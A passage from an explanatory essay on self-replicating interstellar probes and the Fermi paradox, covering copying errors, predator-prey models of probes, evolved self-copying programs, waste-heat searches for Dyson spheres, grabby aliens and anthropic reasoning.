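where *m* is the condition at which copying fails completely. Kowald set *q* at 0.95, *m* at 0.1 and *k* at 425, which makes the first round of copying take 500 years. Stars are 5 light years apart, and each flight takes another 500 years. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, need 114,000 more for the next 100, and never get beyond 225. Without errors they would cover that distance in 45,000 years.

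Kowald chose the 5 per cent loss as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows what the same formula gives for smaller losses and for the 100-light-year hops in Barlow's scheme.

| Function lost per copy | Generations before breakdown | Limit with 5-light-year hops | Limit with 100-light-year hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light years | 4,500 light years |
| 1% | 229 | 1,100 light years | 23,000 light years |
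| 0.1% | 2,300 | 11,500 light years | 230,000 light years |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 115,000 light years | 2.3 million light years |

Probes that make long hops could cross the Milky Way's 100,000 light years even if each round of copying reduced their function by 0.1 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fill a galaxy in two or three rounds, so even if each round reduced their function by 5 per cent, they would keep 86 per cent of it after three.

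Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid the catastrophe, but he argues that nobody would bother, because greater accuracy requires more time and machinery. Explorers who live for a few thousand years at most would want quick results and would have little scientific or military interest in very distant stars. This may be true of explorers, but it is less convincing for a civilisation that wants to fill the galaxy or for an AI that does not age, and by Hart's reasoning one exception would be enough.

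Ellery answers that error-correcting codes would protect the probe's plans, while precise measurement and calibration would maintain the quality of its manufacturing. The probe would need both, because the errors Kowald describes arise in cutting, welding and assembly, and can build up even if the data in the probe's computers never changes. Calibration should work if the probe can check its tools against something that stays the same in every generation, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom. Engineers have long used machine tools to make more accurate ones, so quality does not have to fall with each copy.

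The plans are easier to protect. Frank Tipler had argued that designers could make any mutant stillborn, and Wiley suggests that a simple checksum, a short number calculated from all the data in a file, might be enough. With a 256-bit checksum, a random error has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of going undetected. Even if all 10⁴⁷ of Sagan and Newman's probes contained errors, the chance that any of them would pass the test is about 1 in 10³⁰. The weak point is the machinery that carries out the test, since a probe that skips the test can copy any error into its descendants.

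Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect a replicator to become worn or damaged after making a finite number of copies. The population still continues if each probe builds enough working successors before it wears out.

### Limits on the number of copies

Makers who wanted their probes to stop at some point could build in a limit. *To evolve or not to evolve* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) lists controls for replicating machines on the Moon, such as withholding essential metals, preventing the machines from learning, and using error correction to stop them from evolving. Withholding metals would not work on a probe that mines them itself, light years from its makers.

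In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) considers a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes. A human cell's telomeres lose 50 to 200 units of DNA at each division, and the cell stops dividing after about 50 divisions. A probe could likewise carry a count of its generations and stop copying itself at a set limit.

The limit would have to be strict, because fifty doublings produce about 10¹⁵ machines, or about 10,000 for every star in the Milky Way. A probe with a broken counter would go on multiplying after all the others had stopped, so the makers would need a failure rate below one in 10¹⁵ to expect fewer than one such probe among that many copies. Ellery acknowledges this weakness. A similar failure occurs in cancer, where between 85 and 90 per cent of human tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres and lets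 the cells divide indefinitely.

Wiley uses cancer to argue the opposite. A human body undergoes about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, while probes would need to copy themselves only about 10¹¹ times to explore the galaxy. He infers that the risk of a "cancer" among probes should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk, before allowing for better engineering. But his estimate assumes roughly one probe per star. A swarm that built a million probes at each star would make ten times as many copies as a human body has cell divisions. A runaway lineage could also spread from star to star, whereas a tumour normally dies with its host.

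Reliable copying is not always reassuring. The methods that keep a harmless explorer harmless would also keep a hostile swarm hostile.

### Predators among the probes

If copying were less reliable, some probes might come to prey on others, which would be convenient sources of refined material. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that such predators could keep the number of probes too low for us to notice them. Forgan tested the idea with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and their prey. Let *R* be the number of prey probes at a star and *P* the number of predators, both in thousands. If none travel between stars,

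d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *aRP*,

d*P*/d*t* = *cRP* − *mP*,

with time in millions of years. The prey multiply at a rate *b* until they approach *K*, the number that local resources can support, and predators eat them at a rate *a*. Predators multiply by eating prey, at a rate *c*, and otherwise die off at a rate *m*. Forgan started with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators, and set *b* at 0.6, *a* at 1.333, *c* and *m* at 1, and *K* at 20.

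The prey survive because predators die faster than they reproduce whenever *R* falls below *m*/*c*, which lets the prey recover. Without the limit *K*, both populations rise and fall in a cycle of 8.6 million years, and the equations imply that the number of prey never drops below about 320. With the limit, the swings fade and the star's populations settle at 1,000 prey and about 430 predators.

Forgan then linked 500 stars in a network, put both kinds of probe at one star and let them spread. Prey survived in every version. When he made the flow between stars a million times smaller, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but the final totals were much the same. When he let growth rates, resources or travel vary from star to star, the populations kept fluctuating without dying out.

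With the standard values, predators keep the prey at about 5 per cent of the number the stars could support. That still leaves about a thousand probes at every star, so the reduction does not explain why we see none.

Predators would also have trouble catching an expanding population. Wiley points out that those arising on one side of the expansion cannot overtake the probes leaving on the other side, because predators also have to stop and build copies. They might leave a "shadow" of unvisited stars beyond them. Enough separate outbreaks of predators could surround the original probes, though expansions from other civilisations might fill the gaps.

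Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, reached a different result by changing what the predators eat. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a probe that preys on others could still mine asteroids. With *x* for the original probes and *y* for the predatory mutants, their equations are

d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*,

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy* + *Ay* + *Bx*.

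The new terms are *Ay*, the mutants' growth from raw material, and *Bx*, the rate at which originals turn into mutants. One example starts with 300 of each and sets *α* at 1, *β* at 0.5, *γ* at 0.2, *δ* at 0.1, *A* at 0.95 and *B* at 0.01. Even without prey, the mutants grow at a rate of *A* − *γ*, or 0.75. The originals decline whenever the number of mutants, *y*, is above (*α* − *B*)/*β*, or 1.98. Since *y* starts at 300 and keeps growing, the originals decline from the start and never recover.

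In this model, the mutant predators eliminate their prey, the originals, but then replace them and multiply almost as fast. Chen and colleagues expect this to happen again whenever a new kind of predator arises. However, their equations leave out distance. In the example, the originals grow faster than the mutants on raw material alone, so they might stay ahead at the frontier while mutants took over the space behind them.

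A civilisation in the swarm's path would gain little from either outcome, since both kinds of probe consume the same asteroids. The models are more informative about whether a swarm would stay united. In Chen and colleagues' account, a probe becomes a predator when a mutation stops it from recognising the originals as "self". Argentine ants similarly treat members of their own species as outsiders if their scent is different.

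Chen and colleagues also advise against a "kill code" that stops a probe from foraging once it has changed too much. If one mechanism controls both foraging and recognition, a single mutation is more likely to damage both and produce a predator that can eat only other probes. The population would then fluctuate or level off. Makers who want as many probes as possible would consider that a failure, but those who fear runaway growth might prefer it.

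### Programs that copy themselves

Researchers can watch computer programs evolve, which they cannot do with space probes. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) simulates a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each starting as a random string of 64 bytes. In the paper's main programming language, only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the computer joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program and separates them again. A program can change its own bytes or its partner's while it runs, and the simulation does not reward copying.

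In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs arose and took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup, since a file full of copies compresses much more than a random one. Few replicators were present by chance at the start. Only three of another 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22 per cent of runs in which the researchers planted one hand-written replicator. A lone replicator can fail to spread because its partner may overwrite it before it copies itself.

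Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which two of them co-wrote, weakens that conclusion. The new team built a detector that recognises a replicator before it has spread. Interacting programs produced the first replicator after an average of 5 million tests. Purely random strings took 29 million, but random strings in which about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Random change can therefore find replicators at least as easily as interaction does, but it cannot spread them, because a takeover requires programs that can overwrite one another.

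For the swarm hypothesis, whether replicators can spread matters more than whether they can arise by chance, because a civilisation could design them. In SUBLEQ, a programming language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose by chance even after billions of executions. But when they planted a replicator by hand, its copies often took over quickly. A self-replicating probe would likewise never arise by chance, but it might spread widely once somebody had built one.

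The soup remained varied after a takeover. When the researchers placed programs on a grid where each could reach only its near neighbours, different replicators coexisted and competed. Another experiment used the instructions of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. Several related replicators first filled the grid together, and a more robust kind later replaced them. Nobody designed these programs to resist copying errors, so they are a better guide to carelessly built replicators than to carefully engineered ones.

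The takeovers are conversion rather than hostility to different programs. A typical replicator copies itself into the space beside it whatever that space contains, so it would overwrite a blank string, a rival or an identical copy of itself in the same way. An intolerant program would have to check its neighbour's contents and overwrite it *because* it was different, even when empty space was just as easy to use.

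### Programs that fight

In Core War, a game dating from 1984, players write short programs called warriors that are designed to attack one another. The warriors share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells. Each cell holds one instruction, and any warrior can overwrite any cell. A warrior can kill a rival by placing an invalid instruction where the rival will try to run it, and the last warrior running wins.

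Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. They first evolved a specialist against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the specialists beat or tied with 96 per cent of these warriors, but the average specialist did so against only 28 per cent. The researchers then ran contests of many rounds, in which each new warrior competed against the winners of earlier rounds. They repeated this from 96 starting points and tested the resulting warriors against 317 written by people.

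Over the rounds, the warriors became better at handling opponents they had never met. Warriors from different runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as varied. The trend was weak and appeared only in the average over many runs. Still, it suggests that swarms with separate origins could come to fight in similar ways even if their designs remained unfamiliar to one another.

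In this game, running many independent processes protected a warrior better than covering a lot of memory, because a rival had to stop every process to win. The most successful warriors usually ran many processes at once, and covering more memory helped mainly those with few.

The scoring rewards killing, so the experiment does not show that competition makes programs hostile. The surviving warriors share a fixed number of points at each moment. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one kills the other halfway through, it scores 1.5 and its victim 0.5. A warrior would gain just as much from killing a copy of itself, so the killing is strategic suppression, not intolerance. To test where hostility comes from, an experiment would need to let warriors score as much by leaving their neighbours alone.

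### Minds divided by distance

A swarm could also split without any copying errors, because its parts could learn different things and come to disagree about what their goals meant. If two parts were 10 light years apart and thought a million times faster than humans, each could do the equivalent of 20 million years of human thinking during the 20 years it waited for the other to answer a question.

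In 2001 Robert Bradbury argued on the Extropians mailing list, a forum about radical future technologies, that advanced civilisations probably discourage colonisation because "colonies are likely to be competitors". He thought this explanation much more likely than colonies being too expensive. If he was right, fear of its own descendants would give a civilisation a reason not to become a swarm.

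Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: correction Fermi 2* that the point was interesting but probably an anthropomorphism that came from battles between human tribes. He did not see why distance in time should make a mind break up. Even if small differences built up, he expected the original mind to regard a colony as a net gain.

Yudkowsky then listed the assumptions Bradbury's argument needs to hold for nearly all superintelligent minds. Extra matter and energy must have little value to them, and faster-than-light travel must be impossible. A mind must prefer having no colony to having one with slightly different goals. It must also consider rivals from elsewhere so unlikely that its own colonies worry it more, and expect a mind that splits once to keep splitting. Finally, it must be unable to build probes that do the work without thinking for themselves.

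The last condition is especially doubtful, since a probe could follow fixed instructions and still stop a young civilisation from expanding. The possibility of rivals also changes the choice. Suppose a mind expects to get 90 per cent of a star's possible value if its own colony settles there, and 10 per cent if strangers do. A colony that has drifted is then much better than strangers, unless it is more likely than they are to attack its parent.

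A swarm could prevent drift by stopping its parts from learning, which is one of the controls on Ellery and Eiben's list, but it would then have difficulty with anything its makers had not foreseen. The parts could instead keep exchanging what they learned. Neighbours 5 light years apart would always be at least 5 years out of date with each other, and parts on opposite sides of the galaxy 100,000 years. Each part might still understand its neighbours even if the most distant parts could not understand each other, as can happen with dialects along a chain of villages. A rival could also use the exchange to spread false updates.

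Drift can restart an expansion as well as divide it. Expansion stalls in Geoffrey Landis's model because only one colony in three founds others, and the rest never do. Wiley gave each colony a small chance of switching from one kind to the other, 1 per cent per step in his example. Some colonies at the edge then start sending out ships, and given enough time the expansion reaches every site.

### Policing runaways

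An expander that could not trust distant minds might try to stop them from escaping. In Stuart Armstrong's post *Hidden universal expansion*, "runaways" are other civilisations that see an expansion coming and flee. Armstrong imagines that with a century's warning, humans might hurry to develop AI, surround the Sun with energy collectors and launch ships that the expander might never catch. To stay hidden until it had surrounded potential runaways, the expander would have to delay any engineering visible from a distance, perhaps for years or decades.

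One commenter objected that an expander would not need to surround anybody first, because it could send self-replicating machines to every planet at nearly the speed of light. Someone replied that the next civilisation might see the destruction and flee. Others doubted that fugitives would matter, since the expander could take their new star systems almost as easily as their old one. But fugitives would have billions of years to arm themselves, which could make them a serious problem if war between stars favours defenders.

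Such an expander could leave most matter alone, like Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes. Another commenter suggested that an expander could secure a star system with a couple of thousand tons of observatories and industrial equipment, which would give it enough of a head start to defeat any probe that arrived later. At 2,000 tons per star, guarding 100 billion stars would take about as much material as an asteroid 50 kilometres across, and the galaxy would look empty from a distance.

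The same outposts could watch for rogue probes and breakaway colonies, provided that they stayed loyal. If their makers could keep a hundred billion outposts loyal for millions of years, they could probably keep the rest of the swarm loyal by the same methods, and would need the outposts mainly against outsiders. Without such methods, some of the outposts would eventually go rogue too.

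## What astronomers have searched for and found

An expander that keeps a few thousand tons of machinery at each star would be almost impossible to see from another star. One that uses most of the matter and starlight should be much easier to find, because using energy produces heat. Astronomers have looked for this heat from about 100,000 galaxies and 5 million stars and have found no convincing case.

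### Why a swarm should glow

When a factory or computer runs on starlight, the energy does not disappear. Nearly all of it ends up as heat, which the machine has to radiate into space if it is not to melt. A complete shell of solar collectors with radius *R*, around a star of luminosity *L*, settles at a temperature of

*T* = (*L* / 4πσ*R*²)^¼,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the shell would reach about 394 kelvin. At twice that distance it would reach 278 kelvin, or about 5 degrees Celsius. Objects this warm shine mainly in the mid-infrared, at wavelengths of roughly 7 to 10 micrometres, where ordinary stars are faint. Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers look for such objects, now called Dyson spheres. A galaxy full of them would be dim in visible light and very bright in the infrared.

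Larger radiators would lower the temperature of the waste heat but not the total amount. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a result by Brian Lacki that galaxy-sized structures far colder than 100 kelvin would conflict with microwave observations. A swarm might still escape notice by storing energy, beaming it away or leaving most starlight unused, as Hanson's racing colonists would. A civilisation waiting for a colder universe would also give off little heat. Waste-heat searches therefore test for swarms that are using a lot of energy.

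### A hundred thousand galaxies

The largest search used WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky in infrared light in 2010. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues reported on about 100,000 galaxies that were near enough to appear as more than points of light in WISE's images. The only earlier search, by James Annis in 1999, had covered about a thousandth as many.

The team began with 202,851 extended objects, removed obvious errors and nearby gas clouds, and inspected the remaining 75,846 by eye. No galaxy turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation, and only 50 were bright enough to be turning more than half of it. These 50 are at most weak candidates for alien civilisations. One is Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies where dust around newborn stars absorbs their light and re-emits it as heat. Dust is the main obstacle to such searches,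 although Wright and colleagues expected closer study to bring the limit down to about 25 per cent.

Huang and his co-authors set tighter upper limits on the waste heat from 19,617 nearby galaxies. For each galaxy, they assumed that *all* the mid-infrared light was waste heat, added a margin for error and calculated how much waste heat there could be. For heat at 300 kelvin, the typical limit was 1.8 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies, about one in 6,200, could be producing waste heat equal to 21 per cent or more of that starlight.

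The limits on individual galaxies are more convincing than the 0.016 per cent figure. That figure comes from the standard rule that if a search of *N* cases finds nothing, the true share is probably below 3/*N*. But Huang and colleagues count in *N* only the galaxies that are too faint to contain that much waste heat, so a galaxy that did contain it could not have been counted. Their numbers imply that nearly 1,000 of the 19,617 are too bright to rule out this way. They had also removed galaxies whose colours suggested heavy star formation or a bright central black hole, and they acknowledge that a galaxy full of Dyson spheres might have similar colours. Dust and black holes probably explain all these galaxies, but the 0.016 per cent figure depends on that assumption.

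The surveys are stronger evidence against swarms if swarms cannot cross between galaxies. Each galaxy is then a separate test, and finding no complete conversion in 100,000 means that fewer than about 3 galaxies in 100,000 have been completely converted. If swarms can cross, neighbouring galaxies tend to be converted together, so an untouched Milky Way already makes untouched neighbours likely. In Kipping's model, slow swarms could fill half the universe even if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced one, and a sample of 100,000 would then probably include no galaxy where a swarm began.

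Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, review these and other searches for observable traces of technology. They report no promising candidates among galaxies, including those too dim for their mass. They suggest that very advanced civilisations may gather around the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies instead of spreading out, since collectors there could gather as much energy as collectors around roughly a tenth of a galaxy's stars. That is possible, but we would expect the same results if no such civilisations existed.

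### Seven strange stars

The best-known candidates in the Milky Way come from Project Hephaistos, a search based at Uppsala University. In 2024 Matías Suazo and his colleagues examined about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and picked out seven that were brighter than expected at wavelengths of 12 and 22 micrometres. All seven were red dwarfs, and their light was consistent with partial Dyson spheres that captured 7 to 17 per cent of each star's output.

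Dust could produce the same infrared excess, but stars with that much dust are usually young. In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied the seven stars and three similar ones. They found ordinary, mature red dwarfs, and the spectra they had for some of them showed no sign of youth. They still had no clear explanation for most of the extra infrared light.

Other astronomers suspected that the light came from behind the stars. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves that we can detect, but distant galaxies with active black holes often do. The astronomers proposed that dusty galaxies of this kind lay almost exactly behind the stars. They followed up with *High-resolution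 imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025).

Images from the James Webb Space Telescope then settled the cases of candidates D and E. They show a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star and billions of light years behind it (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026, the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper). For candidate D, the star supplies about 80 per cent of the light at 5.6 micrometres but only about 2 per cent at 15 micrometres. A Dyson sphere that fitted the original data would be too close to its star for Webb to separate the two, so a visibly separate source cannot be one.

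*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), also by Ren and his colleagues, used older images and found strong signs of contamination for B and C, suggestive ones for A, and marginal ones for E and F. It found none for D, but Webb showed that D is contaminated too, so the remaining candidates could also be contaminated even if older images show little sign of it. Counting the radio source near G, all seven original candidates now have at least a marginal sign of a background source.

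The Hephaistos team had considered background galaxies and thought they could explain only a few candidates. The chance that a suitable galaxy lay within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star was about 1 in 80,000. The team applied this to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments. But as Zackrisson and colleagues point out, some of those stars may have been detectable at those wavelengths only because a galaxy lay behind them. Applying the same chance to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments. A search for rare objects can therefore also select chance alignments, although 60 is an overestimate because other checks would have caught some of these galaxies.

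Even a confirmed partial Dyson sphere would be weak evidence for a hegemonising swarm, because it would show that someone had captured a tenth of a small star's light while the stars around it remained untouched.

### Artefacts in the Solar System

Probes might also have left traces close to Earth. Vidal and colleagues point out that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. They reject Hart's and Tipler's conclusion that we are alone, because hardly anyone has searched systematically for probes or their remains.

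The search for alien artefacts in the solar system has large gaps. Spacecraft have photographed the Moon in enough detail to show objects half a metre across, and computers have picked out the Apollo 15 landing site in these images, but nobody has yet searched the whole set. The global map of Mars shows details down to about 100 metres, the radar map of Venus about a kilometre, and the images of Uranus's moons about 10 kilometres. A dead probe the size of a car could lie on almost any of these surfaces without our knowing. On Earth, erosion and the movement of the crust make it unlikely that anyone would find artefacts more than about 4 million years old.

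Some searches have found oddities. Beatriz Villarroel's team found nine star-like points on a photographic plate from April 1950, seven years before the first satellite. The points were missing from plates taken half an hour earlier and six days later. The team also reported that such points are unusually rare in the Earth's shadow, as expected if they were sunlight reflecting off objects in orbit. Watters and colleagues disputed that result in a 2026 study, and other researchers suspect flaws in the photographic emulsion. Some astronomers have also suggested that 'Oumuamua, an interstellar object that passed through the Solar System in 2017, was a light sail, but there are natural explanations too.

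Ellery suggests more specific evidence to look for. If a probe had built nuclear reactors on the Moon, they should have left unusual isotope ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium in the soil, which chemists can test for. He doubts that we could recognise asteroid mining, because a probe's waste would be hard to distinguish from natural material. He also suggests that a visiting probe might have buried something for us in return for the resources it took, perhaps a machine able to build almost anything, but this depends on a guess about how aliens would behave towards us.

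All these searches are for visitors that changed little. A probe on the Moon would prove that someone had come but had left the Earth alone.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson and three colleagues argued in 2021 that we already have indirect evidence of aggressively expanding aliens. Their paper calls these aliens "loud", but they are better known as "grabby aliens". They visibly change the space they hold and prevent new civilisations from arising there.

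The argument begins with the physicist Brandon Carter's idea that life must pass several "hard steps" before it becomes intelligent. A hard step is one that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life and the origin of complex cells may have been hard steps. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time *t* grows roughly as *t*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is about 64 times as likely to produce intelligence, and one that stays habitable a hundred times as long is about a trillion times as likely.

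Small stars can shine for trillions of years. If their planets can support life, nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future, which would make humanity surprisingly early. Hanson and his colleagues calculated that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets remain habitable for less than 50 billion years.

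Loud aliens would explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. If they will fill the universe within the next few billion years, no new civilisation can appear after that, so all of them must appear early. Our arrival time would then be ordinary among the civilisations that get a chance to exist.

The model has three parameters:

- **The power *n*** sets how steeply the rate at which loud civilisations appear rises with time. The authors estimated it from the number of apparent hard steps in the history of life on Earth.
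- **A constant** sets how common loud civilisations are. They chose it by assuming that we appeared at a typical time among the dates when loud civilisations arise.
- **The speed of expansion** comes from the empty sky. Slow expanders would be visible for a long time before they arrived, so if we see none, they are probably fast.

Hanson and his colleagues estimated that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. They also concluded that quiet civilisations must be rare. If our galaxy has ever had even one other quiet civilisation, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations can have become loud.

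An empty sky cannot confirm this model, because the model's estimate of expansion speed is itself based on the empty sky. The evidence for loud aliens is that humans appeared early in the universe's history. That evidence disappears if planets around small stars are unsuitable for life or if there were no hard steps in the evolution of intelligent life.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills and three colleagues argued that an evolutionary step need not have been unlikely just because it seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without a trace, or the first to take it may have prevented others from doing so. They proposed that the Earth's changing environment controlled the timing of these steps. Large animals, for example, could not evolve until the air held enough oxygen,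 but may not have needed extraordinary luck after that.

If Mills and his colleagues are right, intelligence may take a few billion years on any suitable planet, and the *t*ⁿ rule fails. Humans would not be especially early, so loud aliens would not be needed to explain our timing. But their argument also implies that civilisations are more common, which makes it more puzzling that we haven't found any. It removes a piece of evidence for aggressive expanders, but it isn't evidence that they do not exist.

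### Why we could not see a swarm from inside

Observers like us could not arise in a region that a swarm had already converted, so all of them will be in untouched places, even if such places are extremely rare. This selection effect makes an intact Solar System weaker evidence against swarms than it first appears.

The selection effect applies only to the observer's own surroundings. We can observe distant galaxies without living in them, so their natural appearance is less biased evidence against swarms. However, as in Olson's model, very fast swarms would be visible from few of the places they had not yet reached.

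Kipping compares two assumptions about how to reason from our own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Observers like us all live in untouched places, whether the universe is almost empty or 99.9 per cent full. Finding ourselves in an untouched place is therefore certain in both cases and tells us almost nothing about how full the universe is.

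Under the *self-indication assumption*, we should give more weight to possible universes that contain more observers. Kipping assumes that civilisations become more common in proportion to λ, the rate at which new swarms arise. The untouched share of the universe is exp(−*k*λ), where *k* depends on the swarms' speed and the time available. The number of observers is therefore proportional to

λ exp(−*k*λ).

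Few civilisations arise if λ is very low, and swarms leave almost no room for them if it is very high. The product is greatest when *k*λ is 1, at which point swarms fill 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the universe.

| *k*λ | Share of the universe already full | Weight compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 63% | 1 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.09 |
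| 10 | 99.995% | 0.001 |

The peak at 63 per cent is not a precise prediction, because any universe between about 21 and 93 per cent full gets at least half the maximum weight.

Kipping also considers counting moments of experience instead of observers. A rough calculation then favours universes with a high λ, which produce many civilisations and fill up quickly. He warns that a proper calculation would have to include the lifetimes of stars and civilisations.

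Philosophers disagree about these assumptions because each leads to conclusions that many people find absurd. With self-sampling, the result depends on who counts as an observer. Self-sampling also supports the Doomsday Argument, which holds that we should expect humanity to end fairly soon, because otherwise we would be surprisingly early among all the humans who will ever live. Self-indication avoids this but favours large populations even without other evidence. If two theories of physics fitted every experiment equally well, but one implied a trillion times as many observers, we would have to be almost certain that that one was true.

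Kipping thinks self-indication gives the swarm hypothesis some support. If there were no swarms, self-indication would favour a universe crowded with civilisations, but we see no others. Swarms would explain this by destroying the places where observers could arise, although he accepts that other explanations are possible.

His result depends on civilisations and swarms becoming more common together, as they would if a fixed share of civilisations became swarms. If that share can also vary, self-indication favours a universe with many civilisations and very few swarms, because that universe contains the most observers. Self-indication then supports quiet neighbours at least as much as swarms.

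### Other explanations for the silence

The simplest alternative is that civilisations are rare. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes largely from multiplying best guesses as if they were known values. Ivliev summarises them as concluding that the biology is so uncertain that we could plausibly be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe.

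For example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that one star in a billion produces a civilisation and a 50 per cent chance that only one in 10²⁰ does. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, there is then about a 50 per cent chance that we are alone, even though the average prediction is 50 civilisations, which makes silence look astonishing. Rarity explains the silence without assuming anything about how aliens behave, so the silence is not evidence that they would be peaceful.

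Settlers might also have spread through the galaxy and left gaps. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, found that the movement of stars alone would carry settlements across the galaxy within 300 million years, however slow the ships. They then allowed settlements to die. If a settlement lasts for an average time *T*ₛ and can found a new one every *T*ₗ years, the share of suitable systems with living settlements levels off at

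1 − *T*ₗ / *T*ₛ.

If settlements last a million years and can found a new one every 500,000, half of the suitable systems are empty at any time. In one modelled case, where only 3 per cent of systems were suitable and settlements lasted a million years, a place like Earth had about a 10 per cent chance of having gone at least a million years without a visit. In another, settlements survived in small clusters that kept resettling one another, and a place outside the clusters had about an 89 per cent chance of having gone that long without a visit.

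Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues make a good case that peaceful settlers could be common without being here now. Their explanation works less well for swarms. A machine population could use any asteroid, so it would not have to wait for a suitable planet, and its branches need not die. If its outposts last a billion years instead of a million, the empty share in the first example falls from 50 per cent to 0.05 per cent. A swarm would also leave much clearer traces than a short-lived colony.

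Expansion may instead be quiet. Ivliev expects civilisations that spread as insurance against disaster to leave weak traces, such as dormant probes, small-scale mining, stores of biological information, and groups of neighbouring planets with unusual features. He also argues that even quiet probes should have reached the Solar System if an old civilisation had developed nearby, so finding none would be evidence against such a civilisation. That evidence is still weak, because nobody has searched most of the places where a small probe could be.

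Finally, aliens may know about us and leave us alone on purpose. John Ball called this the zoo hypothesis in 1973, and Carl Sagan and William Newman later suggested that visitors might have bypassed the Solar System because intelligence was evolving here. Kipping notes that critics object that one policy would have to hold across the galaxy, even though messages take tens of thousands of years to cross it. The hypothesis therefore commits the monocultural fallacy unless someone enforces the policy. An expander that reached every star first could enforce it with machines, so the zoo hypothesis may require a single power that dominates the galaxy yet tolerates minds unlike its own.

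### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far the silence should change someone's mind. Suppose civilisations are equally likely to be common or rare, and expanding civilisations are equally likely to be swarms or to tolerate others. "Common" here means that enough civilisations arose early enough for expanders to have reached us by now. For each of the four cases, the table gives an illustrative chance that we would find an intact Solar System and an empty sky. Multiplying that chance by the case's starting probability, then dividing by the sum of the four products, gives the case's new probability.

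| Case | Before | Chance of silence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common swarms | 25% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Common tolerant expanders | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| Rare swarms | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| Rare tolerant expanders | 25% | 100% | 40% |

The silence almost rules out common, early swarms. But it lowers the overall probability that expanding civilisations are swarms only from 50 to 40 per cent, because rare swarms are as consistent with silence as rare tolerant expanders. Someone who started out 90 per cent sure that civilisations were rare would lower the probability of swarms only from 50 to 49 per cent.

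The 1 per cent in the first row does not account for the selection effect. Under the self-sampling assumption, any observer like us is certain to find the Solar System intact, so only the empty sky counts as evidence. If swarms are fast enough that survivors would see an empty sky half the time, the 1 per cent rises to 50 per cent, and the probability that expanding civilisations are swarms stays at 50 per cent.

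Self-indication has the opposite effect on the example. Suppose the universe would produce a thousand times as many observers if civilisations were common, before subtracting those that swarms would prevent from existing. Each "common" row then gets a thousand times as much weight, and the probability of common tolerant expanders rises to about 98 per cent.

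## Experiments with AI systems

Researchers can infer little about how an advanced mind would treat a stranger from the lack of detected alien civilisations, but they can test existing AI systems. Most of these tests use language models, which learn to predict text from huge amounts of human writing before developers train them further as assistants. Any bias the models show may therefore be copied from humans.

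### A taste for machine-written text

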